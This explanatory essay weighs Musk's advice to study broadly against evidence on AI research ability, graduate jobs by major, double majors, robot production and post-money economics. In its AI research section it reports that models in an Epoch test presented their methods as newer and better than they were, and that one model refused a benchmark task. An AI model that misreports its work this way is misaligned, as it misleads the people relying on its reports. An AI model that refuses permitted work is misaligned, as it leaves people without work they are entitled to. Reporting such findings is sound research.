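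They then compared how much computing time each needed to reach the same score. If the best expert needed 20 hours and the model needed 10, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. That average covers seven tasks because the model refused one. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Opus's runs cost $282 each on average, while an expert's cost $9,123 including salary.

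The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. If the recent pace held through a four-year degree, the multiplier would grow 65,000-fold, which is too much to treat as a forecast. Even at the older pace it would grow about elevenfold, so learning to plan experiments more efficiently than a machine looks like a poor reason to choose a course.

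After each experiment in these tasks, the model received a score that showed whether it was getting closer. Most of life lacks such feedback: the council can count deaths, but it will wait years to learn whether a new junction has prevented any. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. One would expect a drop, but with so few tasks it could be chance. The comparison also puts the model at a disadvantage, because the experts had worked with the score.

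### Working without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an AI agent questions that had no automatic score. The questions came from two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when new data no longer resemble what a model expects. The researchers who had written those papers set out the questions without hinting at an approach. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on the AI model and a further budget for experiments. The same researchers then graded the agent's papers as they would a submission to a leading conference.

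The agent did all the engineering, and the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Its initial ideas resembled the authors' own first approaches, but it abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. In one run it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other it tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could, which one author called "a huge leap". AI reviewers criticised draft after draft, often for the same faults the authors later found, and the agent responded mostly by adding caveats. Both times it left more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

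Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that an AI had written what they were grading. Opus 4.8 is also older than the model that did so well in TasteVal. But Kirgis and colleagues found the same faults when they repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The faults were in choosing the next step, especially in judging when to persist and when to start again.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that provided a score but asked for an invention. The research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of computing time each to devise a new way of improving a trained model. It compared their methods with a recent human one, unknown to either model, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After an adjustment for speed, Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older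 techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments and benefited from lucky results, and their write-ups made the methods sound newer and better than they were.

Two later models probably knew the human method from their training but still fell short of it. So a shortage of ideas can't be the whole explanation, because the models also had trouble carrying out a known idea.

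Some failures of this kind may be easy to correct. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) describes an AI scientist that prefers simple explanations and runs its experiments where those explanations disagree. Both are good scientific habits, but together they keep the AI testing small variations on its existing explanations, so it may never find the evidence that would prove it wrong. The paper suggests spreading the first experiments widely across unexplored conditions and then concentrating on whatever looks odd. The AI's problem was in asking the right question, as Musk would expect, but the suggested fix is a rule that a programmer can write into the system, and it doesn't require a better-educated user.

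### Letting the AI pose the task

Ko Fujimura, of Otsuma Women's University in Japan, has let an AI choose its own research questions. In the system described in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), a person sets only a broad area, in one or two sentences. The AI agent writes a dozen or more candidate questions, discards those that are trivial or impossible to check, has another model criticise the best five, and picks one. Choosing the question took between 33 and 72 minutes. The agent then does the study and writes the paper.

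All five runs produced a finished paper without research advice from a person. The questions were respectable, such as whether satellite data can help map small wetlands. AI reviewers rated most of the papers at about the standard of a workshop, a less selective kind of scientific meeting, and gave them low marks for novelty and for how widely the findings apply. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the agent's study design. Fujimura considers the system weakest at choosing a question that matters and whose answer is in doubt.

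The trial runs are better evidence of what is left for people to do. When the instructions set the field as computer science, the agent chose topics within it. In one run, seven of its 15 candidates were about storage, compression and similar topics, apparently because Fujimura's instructions had limited the agent's own storage. He then removed the field and added a sentence that suggested looking for social problems with open data. In the next run, 14 of the 15 candidates concerned society, in areas such as disasters, food and health. He changed other instructions at the same time, so the added sentence may not explain the whole shift. But if one sentence can cause most of it, the person who writes that sentence has a good deal of influence over the research and needs very little prompting skill to use it.

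Something similar applies to a figure from Anthropic. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the company says people now make only a single-digit percentage of "directional decisions". That small share could still include the most important decisions. The council, for example, makes one decision to protect cyclists, and its engineers then make a thousand about kerbs and lights.

### Are questions scarce?

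*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues, roughly, that scientists with AI will have too many things to test rather than too few, which suggests that asking good questions may not be the scarce skill. If AI makes hypotheses much easier to produce, a person or an AI agent has to select among them before any reaches a laboratory.

A backlog of untested ideas can grow even when testing speeds up. Suppose a laboratory's researchers used to come up with ten hypotheses a month and test five. With AI, they come up with 40 and test ten. They test twice as many, but their backlog now grows by 30 a month instead of five.

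This laboratory has plenty of questions but has to be choosier about which to test. It now leaves three-quarters of its ideas untested, up from half. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* describes this choice as weighing how plausible an idea is, what a test would cost and how much uncertainty the result would remove. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) reports a similar shift at a physics laboratory that works with AI agents, where researchers spend less effort on software and more on ideas, strategy and verifying results.

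AI is not yet good at this sort of choice. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. An AI had written all the proposals, so people were judging questions that a machine had posed. The researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals in which the scorers felt confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would pick the preferred proposal 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Fable 5, picked it 60 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50.

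Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. So judgement about what to research has not improved in step with performance on those general tests.

But the 77 per cent figure is a less reliable human standard than it appears, because the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before they talked. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposal would have led to something useful. And Fable 5 reached 69 per cent when the two proposals addressed different problems, which is closer to the choice a laboratory makes when deciding what to work on next. With 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points either way. For now, people still judge proposals better than the models do, though perhaps not by much.

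People may also lose the judgement they have. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) cites mathematician Terence Tao's warning about a "flattening of the difficulty profile" of a field. Mathematicians learn which problems are deep partly by struggling to solve them. If they can hand every problem to an AI, easy and hard ones start to look alike, and it becomes harder to pick out the few that would lead to new areas of research. According to the article, people will still have to pick them. A student who wants to choose such problems has a reason to spend years on one field, because a feel for its difficulties is hard to get from an introductory course.

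### What people want

Even an AI that judged research perfectly would not settle how many minutes of drivers' time the council should give up to save a cyclist's life. It might predict very accurately how the residents would vote, but their claim to decide rests on the fact that they will drive and cycle on those roads, not on being good at deciding. A cleverer machine therefore gives them no reason to give up the choice, although they could still do so out of laziness or trust.

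This is probably the part of "formulate the question" that people will keep longest, and it fits Musk's English wording about knowing what to ask the robots for. Machines are already increasingly posing the tasks wherever somebody sets the area. They are taking over the choice of the next step even faster, at least where the work is scored.

Broad study ought to help people choose aims, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. People mostly choose from the aims they have heard of. A councillor who knows that Dutch towns filled with cars after the Second World War, and that protests over road deaths helped change them, may hope for more change than one who thinks the Dutch have always cycled. History and literature are useful because they record what people wanted and whether they were glad to get it. Some engineering helps too, since people seldom ask for things they believe are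 impossible.

As with the house on the sloping plot, though, a little exposure may be enough to suggest an aim, and an AI can supply the details.

TasteVal contains one more hint in favour of breadth. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and it found none with a truly new component. The best ones mostly combined existing methods, and none borrowed from another field in a surprising way. The human experts didn't invent anything either, and 72 per cent of their submissions were also combinations of known methods. But Jaffe and Sherburn had chosen people with research experience directly related to each task, which was sensible if they wanted a high standard, so the study doesn't show what a well-read outsider would have asked the AI to try.

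## Does broad study pay in the job market?

Musk did not promise that broad study leads to a job, but students who follow his advice will have to earn a living unless work becomes optional before they graduate. Many recent graduates are struggling to find work that uses their degrees.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York tracks Americans aged 22 to 27 who have at least a bachelor's degree. In the third quarter of 2026 their unemployment rate was 5.2 per cent, the lowest in more than a year, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). It had been 3.6 per cent in March 2019. Underemployment, the share of graduates in jobs that typically don't require a degree, edged up to 42.5 per cent.

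### Unemployment and pay by major

The New York Fed also publishes figures for 73 college majors once a year. The newest came out in February 2026 but describe 2024, so they predate the current AI models. Techstrong.it, a technology trade site, gives these:

| Major, 2024 data | Median early-career pay | Unemployed | Underemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer engineering | $90,000 | 7.8% | 15.8% |
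| Computer science | $87,000 | 7.0% | 19.1% |
| All majors | $58,000 | 4.2% | 39.4% |
| Philosophy | $52,000 | 5.1% | 47.1% |

Anthropology had the highest unemployment rate, at 7.9 per cent, as Ngo (2026) reports in *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate*. In the previous year's figures, English and history majors each had an unemployment rate of about 4.6 per cent and median pay of about $45,000, according to Entrepreneur's *These Are the College Majors With the Lowest Unemployment Rates*.

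Most engineers do much better than the computer engineers in the table. Wally Boston's *Earnings, Underemployment, and Unemployment Rates for Recent College Graduates* lists engineering among the fields with the lowest unemployment. Almost all the engineering majors that rank in the top 15 for early-career pay are still in the top 15 by mid-career.

Headlines about philosophers finding work more easily than programmers are correct but misleading. A philosophy graduate who takes a café job counts as underemployed rather than unemployed. A computer science graduate who expects a good offer may turn down the same job and keep looking, and so count as unemployed. The New York Fed (2026) also leaves out anyone still enrolled in school. Its pay figures cover only full-time workers whose highest degree is a bachelor's, so a philosophy major who became a well-paid lawyer doesn't raise the median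 for philosophy.

The underemployment rate is a rough measure too. The New York Fed treats a job as a graduate job if at least half the people doing it say it requires a bachelor's degree. Georgetown CEW's *How Many College Graduates Are Really Underemployed* (2026) objects that high estimates overlook the extra pay graduates earn and the mix of education levels within an occupation.

Unemployment rates for small majors vary a lot from year to year. The Art Newspaper (2024) reported that art history majors had an unemployment rate of 8 per cent, among the highest. A year later, The College Fix's *Computer engineering grads face double the unemployment rate of art history majors* reported a rate of 3 per cent, less than half that of computer engineers. Demand for art historians probably didn't change that much in a year. If a survey reaches 300 graduates in a subject and the true rate is 5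 per cent, chance alone can produce a result from about 2.5 to 7.5 per cent. One year's figure is therefore a poor reason to choose or reject art history.

### Why a major does not measure breadth

Even accurate figures for each major would not test Musk's advice, because a humanities degree is not necessarily broad. A student who spends four years on Kant and formal logic has specialised, and may well have a narrower education than a computer science student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which requires humanities and arts subjects.

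The table mostly measures how much employers want particular skills. Boston notes that criminal justice and performing arts have the highest underemployment, at 65.8 and 63.9 per cent. Both subjects prepare students for specific work. Many American police forces hire people without degrees, so a criminal justice graduate who joins one counts as underemployed even though she is doing the job she trained for.

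Students who choose engineering may also differ from those who choose English in mathematical ability, interest in money or willingness to move for a job, so some of the pay gap would remain if they swapped majors. A fair test would compare students with the same major and similar grades, looking at whether they used their electives to take more of their main subject or spread them over several fields. Nobody seems to have published such a test, but economists have studied several related choices.

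### General and vocational education

Specialising may help people find a first job but leave them struggling when that job changes. Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues looked for this pattern among adults in 11 countries in *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle* (2017). Vocational education, unlike general education, prepares people for a particular occupation, such as plumbing or bookkeeping.

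Hanushek and colleagues compared how the employment gap between vocationally and generally educated people changed with age, because the two groups probably differed before they started and a direct comparison would be unfair. In an invented example, 85 per cent of the vocational group and 80 per cent of the general group have jobs at 25, compared with 65 and 70 per cent at 55. The general group starts five percentage points behind and ends five ahead, a relative improvement of ten points. Any difference in ability between the groups cancels out if it is the same at every age.

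The study found strong support for a trade-off, especially in countries with large apprenticeship programmes. Vocational education helped young people into work, and general education helped people stay employed later. This offers some support for Musk's advice, which also favours knowledge that is not tied to one occupation. But a general education can be narrow, and the study compares 25-year-olds with 55-year-olds who went to school in a different era. Its survey data also date from the 1990s, when a bookkeeper could lose her job to software while graduates with a general education moved into offices that used more of it. AI now does a good deal of office work, so general education may now lead people towards the jobs most at risk.

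The economist Ofer Malamud studied the timing of specialization by comparing England with Scotland. English students usually choose their subject before university, whereas Scottish students traditionally study several subjects for the first two years. In a survey of 1980 graduates, Malamud found that English graduates were more likely than Scottish ones to enter occupations unrelated to their degrees. Graduates who switched fields in this way earned less at first, but their pay grew faster and caught up after several years.

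The Scottish students had apparently used their early years at university to find out what suited them, which was the reason Musk gave in 2021 for reading widely. They benefited by choosing a better field, whether or not they remembered the subjects they dropped. Scottish honours degrees also usually take a year longer than English ones, so breadth isn't the only difference between the systems. A good match is worth less if AI transforms the occupation soon after the student chooses it, but more people will then have to switch, and what they lose by switching will matter more.

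### Do technical skills go out of date?

Deming and Noray (2020) argued that computing graduates start on high pay but lose some of their advantage as younger people arrive with newer skills. In their model, workers become more productive at tasks they have practised, but in fast-changing careers they must keep learning new ones from scratch, so experience is worth less. Using the American Community Survey for 2009 to 2017, they found that graduates in computer science, engineering and business had their largest pay advantage when they entered the labour market, and that it then declined rapidly. An earlier version, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (2018), reported a fall of more than 50 per cent in the first decade for applied science and technology degrees.

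People who advise against narrow technical training often cite this result, but newer evidence contradicts it. *College Majors and Earnings Growth* (Choi, Kinsler and colleagues, US Census Bureau, 2026) matched the same survey to employers' earnings records, which made it possible to follow individuals for many years. It found that the earnings of engineering and computer science majors grow at least as fast as those of other majors, including humanities majors.

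The two methods can disagree even if neither team mishandled its data. Deming and Noray compared graduates of different ages from different graduating classes. If computer scientists who graduated in 1995 always earned $10,000 a year more than their classmates, and those who graduated in 2015 always earned $25,000 more, a 2017 survey would find an advantage of $25,000 among people in their twenties and $10,000 among people in their forties. The advantage would seem to fade with age, even though no graduate's advantage had shrunk. Following the same people as they age avoids this problem, so the newer result deserves more trust.

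Choi and colleagues followed workers who built their careers before AI could write most code. Revelio Labs, a company that analyses employment data, reports that computer science majors' first-year pay advantage over their classmates has dropped to about $27,000, after more than a decade above $40,000. This drop is between graduating classes rather than over workers' careers, so it isn't new evidence for Deming and Noray's conclusion about ageing skills. Today's students may start with a smaller pay advantage than the people Choi and colleagues followed, and nobody can yet say how fast their pay will grow.

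### Two majors

Double majors are a closer test, because a student with two majors has studied more than one field in some depth. In 2008 the economists Alison Del Rossi and Joni Hersch used a 2003 national survey to compare the pay of American graduates with one major and those with two. Among people without a postgraduate degree, a second major was associated with 2.3 per cent higher earnings on average.

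The average combines two different results. Graduates who paired an arts, humanities or social science subject with business, engineering, science or mathematics earned a good deal more than those who studied only the arts or social science subject, but no more than those who studied only the business or technical one. On these figures, a graduate in philosophy and computer science would earn more than one who studied only philosophy, but no more than one who studied only computer science.

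Broad study may give a student some protection against lost earnings. *Do Double Majors Face Less Risk?*, a 2024 paper by Andrew Hanks and colleagues, found that double majors had 56 per cent more protection than single majors against shocks to earnings. A downturn that cut a single major's pay by 10 per cent would typically cut a double major's by about 4.4 per cent. The protection was greater when the two fields were less alike. This is probably the best evidence that breadth pays, and it fits Collison's advice to combine fields, though his reason was that AI lets one person do more.

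People who take on two majors may be unusually able or energetic, and employers may treat the second major as a sign of that. This possibility, called signaling, appears in the title of a September 2026 working paper listed by the Census Bureau, *Gender Differences in the Returns to Double Majoring: A Case of Signaling?* If signaling explains the results, finishing the second major matters more than what the student learned from it.

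The insurance also works only if the two fields don't lose jobs at the same time. When an oil price crash puts geologists out of work, a geologist with a second major in accounting can look elsewhere. But AI can do parts of programming, accounting and translation, so two very different subjects may both lead to jobs exposed to AI.

### AI and first jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is making it harder to start a career comes from payroll records. In August 2025, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that young workers were losing ground in occupations whose tasks AI can do, such as software development and customer service. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), their update a year later, uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month.

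Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and followed employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. They say that young employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, with 89 workers for every 100 at the start instead of 110. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

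The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young workers for jobs exposed to AI, not because more of those workers left or lost their jobs. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

One explanation Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest is that AI is better at replacing *codified* knowledge, which can be taught from textbooks, than *tacit* knowledge, which people pick up through practice. If so, students of every subject should worry, because a broad education and a specialised degree both consist largely of codified knowledge. But a student who specialises has more time for the laboratory work, projects or placements that teach tacit knowledge.

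Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the losses. Employment trends in the exposed occupations already differed from those elsewhere before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the gap is wider in ADP's records than in national surveys. In their main comparison, employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. The relative decline shrank to 9 points when they compared occupations with similar shares of graduates. It shrank to 8 points, which could be due to chance, when they also controlled for remote work and interest rates. Either something other than AI was hurting jobs for graduates, or AI hurts those jobs in particular. In the second case, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

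Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) instead blame remote work. In *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, they argue that managers find it harder to train new employees at a distance, so companies avoid hiring them. They estimate that this explains 64 per cent of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates, and think the timing fits remote work better than AI. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work alone, the 18-point gap shrank only to 15. Remote work could therefore explain most of the rise among graduates as a whole without explaining most of the gap between occupations.

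In its *Class of 2026* series, the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, points out that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. It concludes that AI probably isn't behind the weak job market and cites a low hiring rate as a major cause. This is a good reason not to blame AI for every graduate's difficulties, but it is weaker evidence about exposed jobs, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among jobs that don't require a degree.

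Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion.

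These findings can all be true if graduates who miss out on one kind of job take another. In *Graduating Into Disruption*, a Census Bureau study published in September 2026, Orr, Tucker and Warren found evidence that many do. They grouped graduates by major rather than by job, and estimated each major's exposure to AI from the jobs its graduates used to take. They then ranked the majors in ten groups by exposure and used earnings records to follow successive graduating classes into whatever work they found.

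After ChatGPT appeared, graduates of the majors most exposed to AI became 5 percentage points less likely to have a job soon after graduating, and their earnings fell by 13 per cent, according to the Census Bureau's summary of *Graduating into Disruption* (2026). More of them worked in shops, hotels and restaurants, a shift Gioino (2026) covers in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors*. Fairlie and Wu's figures would not show this shift, because a computer science graduate who waits tables is not unemployed.

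The gap narrows as graduates change jobs, though it had not closed by the end of the study. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, considers this some of the strongest evidence so far that AI is harming early careers. He adds that the study can't separate the effects of AI from those of the slump in technology hiring that began before ChatGPT, and that earnings in the most exposed majors were already weakening.

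None of these studies compares broadly trained graduates with narrowly trained ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have data on people's occupations but not on what they studied. Orr and colleagues know what graduates studied, and their sample includes double majors, but they ranked graduates by exposure to AI, not by breadth. Their records could probably show whether breadth helps. If computer science graduates with a second, unrelated major lost less than 13 per cent of their earnings after 2022, and those with only computer science lost more, that would be the first direct evidence that breadth protects people from AI.

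### What students are choosing

Students are reacting to AI, but few seem to be doing what Musk recommends. In a poll Johnson reports in *Hard number*, nearly half of US college students said AI was making them reconsider their career plans. Enrolment is a better guide to what students are doing, because people reconsider far more often than they act.

Goldman Sachs looked at where recent graduates of more than 180 majors had found work and how easily AI could automate those jobs (*Fortune*, June 2026). According to a copy of the analysis on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, enrolment fell by over 10 per cent in some majors and rose by about 3 per cent on average in majors that lead to growing occupations with little risk from AI, mainly in healthcare and engineering.

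Courses in nursing and most branches of engineering are specialised and lead to particular occupations. These students are looking for a safer speciality. That is a sensible response to the pay figures, but it is nearly the opposite of studying as widely as possible.

Students choose a major by looking at the jobs their older friends are getting, then graduate several years later into a different market. A surge of computer science graduates reached employers just as technology companies cut back. If enough students now choose nursing or civil engineering for safety, those fields could become crowded too. Studying a second field offers some protection against a poor choice of major, provided too many other students haven't chosen the same second field.

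### One student's choice

A computer science student with eight electives left could take more computing courses or study public health, which would qualify her for jobs at hospitals and health agencies.

About 19 per cent of young computer science graduates with jobs are underemployed. Suppose, then, that a graduate has an 80 per cent chance of a computing job at the median of $87,000 and a 20 per cent chance of another job at $50,000. Her expected pay is $79,600. Suppose also that studying public health raises her chance of work at $87,000 to 85 per cent, because she can apply to hospitals that want someone who understands both their records and their patients. Her expected pay rises to $81,450, a gain of $1,850 a year. Apart from the $87,000, the figures in this example are guesses, but they show that the decision depends on how much public health improves her chance of the better-paid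 work and how much more that work pays.

If the second field fits into her electives, she gives up only the advanced computing courses she would have taken instead. She gains financially unless missing those courses lowers her pay in the better jobs by more than about 2.5 per cent. If the second field takes an extra half-year, she loses $39,800 in expected pay and perhaps $10,000 in fees, and needs about 27 years to earn that back.

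Now suppose AI reduces her chance of a computing job to 60 per cent but hospitals keep hiring, so that public health raises her chance of a good job to 75 per cent. The second field is then worth $5,550 a year and pays for the extra half-year in a little over eight years. If AI reduces hiring in hospital offices too, most of that gain disappears, so she should ask what could reduce hiring in both fields at the same time.

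If she followed Musk's advice literally, she would take the eight courses in eight different fields. She might enjoy this more and learn more about what to ask a machine for. But an employer is unlikely to pay extra for one course each in astronomy, music and law, and no study suggests that such a mixture gives the protection Hanks and colleagues found in a second major. If she needs the degree to earn a living, she could take five courses in public health and use the other three to explore other fields.

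## Could money stop mattering, and what would study then be for?

The computer science student considering public health assumes she will need a salary. If Musk is right about money, she could stop needing one well before she retires.

### What Musk predicts

Musk put the probability of his hopeful outcome at 90 per cent. He told CCTV Finance (央视财经) that the remaining risk of machines replacing people was a reason to take AI safety very seriously.

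In the hopeful outcome, machines produce more than people can consume, which Musk calls an *age of abundance*. Everyone then has a high standard of living, or *universal high income*. The phrase plays on *universal basic income*, a regular cash payment to everyone that covers basic needs. Musk was already using *universal high income* at the UK AI Safety Summit in 2023 but did not explain how the two differ, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*.

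He explained the abundance by comparing working hours. A person works 40 to 50 hours a week for about 40 years, while a robot can work all 168 hours of the week from the day it leaves the factory.

On those figures, a robot that matches a person's speed does the work of nearly four people, so a billion robots would add about as much labour as everyone with a job supplies today. That would make the world much richer, but twice today's labour probably would not satisfy everybody. The 100 billion robots Musk expects in 20 years would do roughly a hundred times today's work, which sounds more like his age of abundance. Yet he told *The Economist* that money will be irrelevant by 2036, according to *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He expects only the first billion robots by then, though software would add to what they produce.

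The CCTV interviewer asked how to prevent a few technology giants from monopolising resources, and how ordinary people would get their share. Musk replied that a few people will not hoard the robots. He said there will be enough robots to do everything people can think of, because there is a limit to how much people can reasonably want. He gave the castle as an example of what anyone could have.

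This addresses hoarding better than it addresses how people would get their share. If robots become as common as sand, nobody gains much by hoarding them. But abundance doesn't guarantee access. Farmers already grow enough food for everyone, yet hundreds of millions of people go hungry because they are too poor to buy it or because war has cut them off.

A reporter raised the same problem more bluntly on 29 September, when Musk repeated his forecast beside President Trump outside the White House. Musk said robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world better medical care than anyone present, including himself, could get. "Not if they haven't got a job," the reporter called back, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*. Musk answered that jobs have always changed and repeated his example of the human computers.

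Many Americans get health insurance through an employer, which is probably what the reporter had in mind. Stanciuc adds that 26.7 million Americans were uninsured for all of last year. Musk addressed whether there will be jobs, but not how someone without one would pay a doctor. His answer also fits poorly with his forecast that work will become optional, because people who don't need jobs don't need reassurance about finding new ones.

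In an April post quoted in Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026), Musk recommended "checks issued by the Federal government" as the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. He thought they would not cause inflation, because the output of goods and services would grow far faster than the money supply. Cheques are useful only while money matters, so perhaps he expects the cheques to come first and money to stop mattering later, though he did not say so to CCTV.

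### Counting the robots

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the humanoid robots in use, and even shipment figures differ. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one worldwide estimate of 19,100, another of more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). A second Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*). The figures may be based on different definitions of a humanoid robot.

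*China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects 50,000 humanoid robots to be shipped in China in 2026. That is a reasonable starting figure because Chinese companies make nearly all humanoid robots, and few were in use before this year.

The number of robots would have to multiply by 2.7 every year to grow from 50,000 to a billion in ten years. If it started at 100,000, it would have to multiply by 2.5, so the disagreement between the counts hardly matters. If it started at 50,000 and only doubled every year, there would be about 51 million robots after ten years, and it would take a little more than 14 years to reach a billion.

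Growth is currently faster than that. IDC's count was more than five times the figure for the first half of 2025. But such growth gets harder to sustain. To reach a billion at a steady growth rate, factories would have to build about 630 million robots in the tenth year alone, roughly seven times the world's current annual output of motor vehicles. IDC expects shipments to pass 750,000 by 2030. If that is a yearly figure, it is less than half of what a steady rate would require that year.

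Musk's later forecasts are lower than his own rule implies. He told CCTV that if the number roughly doubles each year, it will grow tenfold every three or four years (more exactly, 3.3). But he allowed five years for each of the next two tenfold increases, which is growth of about 58 per cent a year.

| Years from now | Musk's forecast | Doubling every year after the first billion |
|---|---|---|
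| 10 | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| 15 | 10 billion | 32 billion |
| 20 | 100 billion | about 1 trillion |

So compared with his rule, he is much bolder about the first decade, when today's students will start their careers, and more cautious about the second.

IDC found that about 69 per cent of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres rather than into ordinary work. The share was 83.8 per cent a year earlier, so practical uses are growing.

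Tesla announced on 21 October that it had started producing Optimus in Fremont, California, on a line designed to make a million robots a year. It did not disclose its output, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026). A month earlier, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) described a report that put output at several hundred robots a week. According to that report, the hands break, suppliers can't keep up, and the AI performs poorly on tasks it has not learned.

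Musk told investors in October that companies outside Tesla should get their first Optimus robots around the end of 2027, and that building 20,000 a week was at least a year away. Each robot has about 10,000 parts, so production can go only as fast as the slowest supplier. Tesla also plans to keep 10,000 to 20,000 robots practising tasks in an "Optimus Academy" to produce training data. By early December, Musk expected large-scale production around the last quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026).

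At its full designed speed, the Fremont line would take a thousand years to build a billion robots. Tesla hopes its second line, in Texas, will eventually make ten million a year, but even at that rate a billion would take a century. Other companies will build robots too, and robots may help build the factories, so a billion is still possible, though ten years looks too soon.

### What would stay scarce

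"You want money for goods and services," Musk told *The Economist*. He argues that money will therefore have no purpose once machines make more of both than anyone can use. This holds only if people reach a point where they want nothing more, and if machines can supply everything they want.

Machines can't supply more land in a particular place. A robot crew can build a castle for anyone, but only a few castles can overlook the same bay. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with machine-made goods, a fixed good such as land, and everything else. When people's tastes are similar, the total rent for the land is

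pS = (β/γ)(M − qX)

Here M stands for the economy's resources apart from land, qX for what people spend on machine-made goods, and β/γ for how much they value land compared with everything else.

Suppose M is 100 and people value land and everything else equally. If they spend 40 on machine-made goods, the rent is 60. If robots make those goods so cheap that people spend only 10, the rent rises to 90, because people use the money they save to outbid each other for the same land. But if people buy so much more at the low prices that they spend 50, the rent falls to 50. So cheap goods don't always make land more expensive, but in either case people need some way to pay for land. Song concludes that money "prices residual scarcity", meaning whatever the machines leave scarce.

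The rent would also affect how much Musk's cheques could buy. The Henry George School's *What Would Henry George Say?* points out that the payments could push up the price of land, because nobody can make more of it, while more robots can produce more ordinary goods to meet the extra spending. The school does not treat this as an argument against the payments.

Land may be less of a problem than it sounds. Trammell and Patel note in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, where someone who only wants a castle could build one. They also put natural resources at only about 5 per cent of the world's income. But land is a problem when many people want the same place, such as a particular bay.

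People also want other people's attention. The economist Alex Imas argues that as goods become cheap, spending will move to services in which customers pay partly for the human being, such as teaching, nursing and therapy. In experiments he describes in *What will be scarce?*, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a print made by a person and 21 per cent to the value of one made by AI, apparently because bidders felt that an AI could always make another. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) goes further, predicting that proof of human involvement will itself become a luxury.

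Philip Trammell doubts that human services will take up much of people's spending. In an interview with Patel, he imagined a Mongolian economist centuries ago who expected automation to give everyone enough horses, yurts and yogurt, leaving people to spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people thought of new things for machines to make, and singers still get a tiny share of what they spend. Imas's prints show that people will pay extra for human work, but not that they will keep doing so as machines offer things nobody has imagined yet. Imas says the data to settle the question don't exist.

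Both accounts are a problem for Musk, because under either one society would still need a way to decide who gets what. In Imas's account, people will want something machines can't provide, while in Trammell's they will keep finding new things to want from machines.

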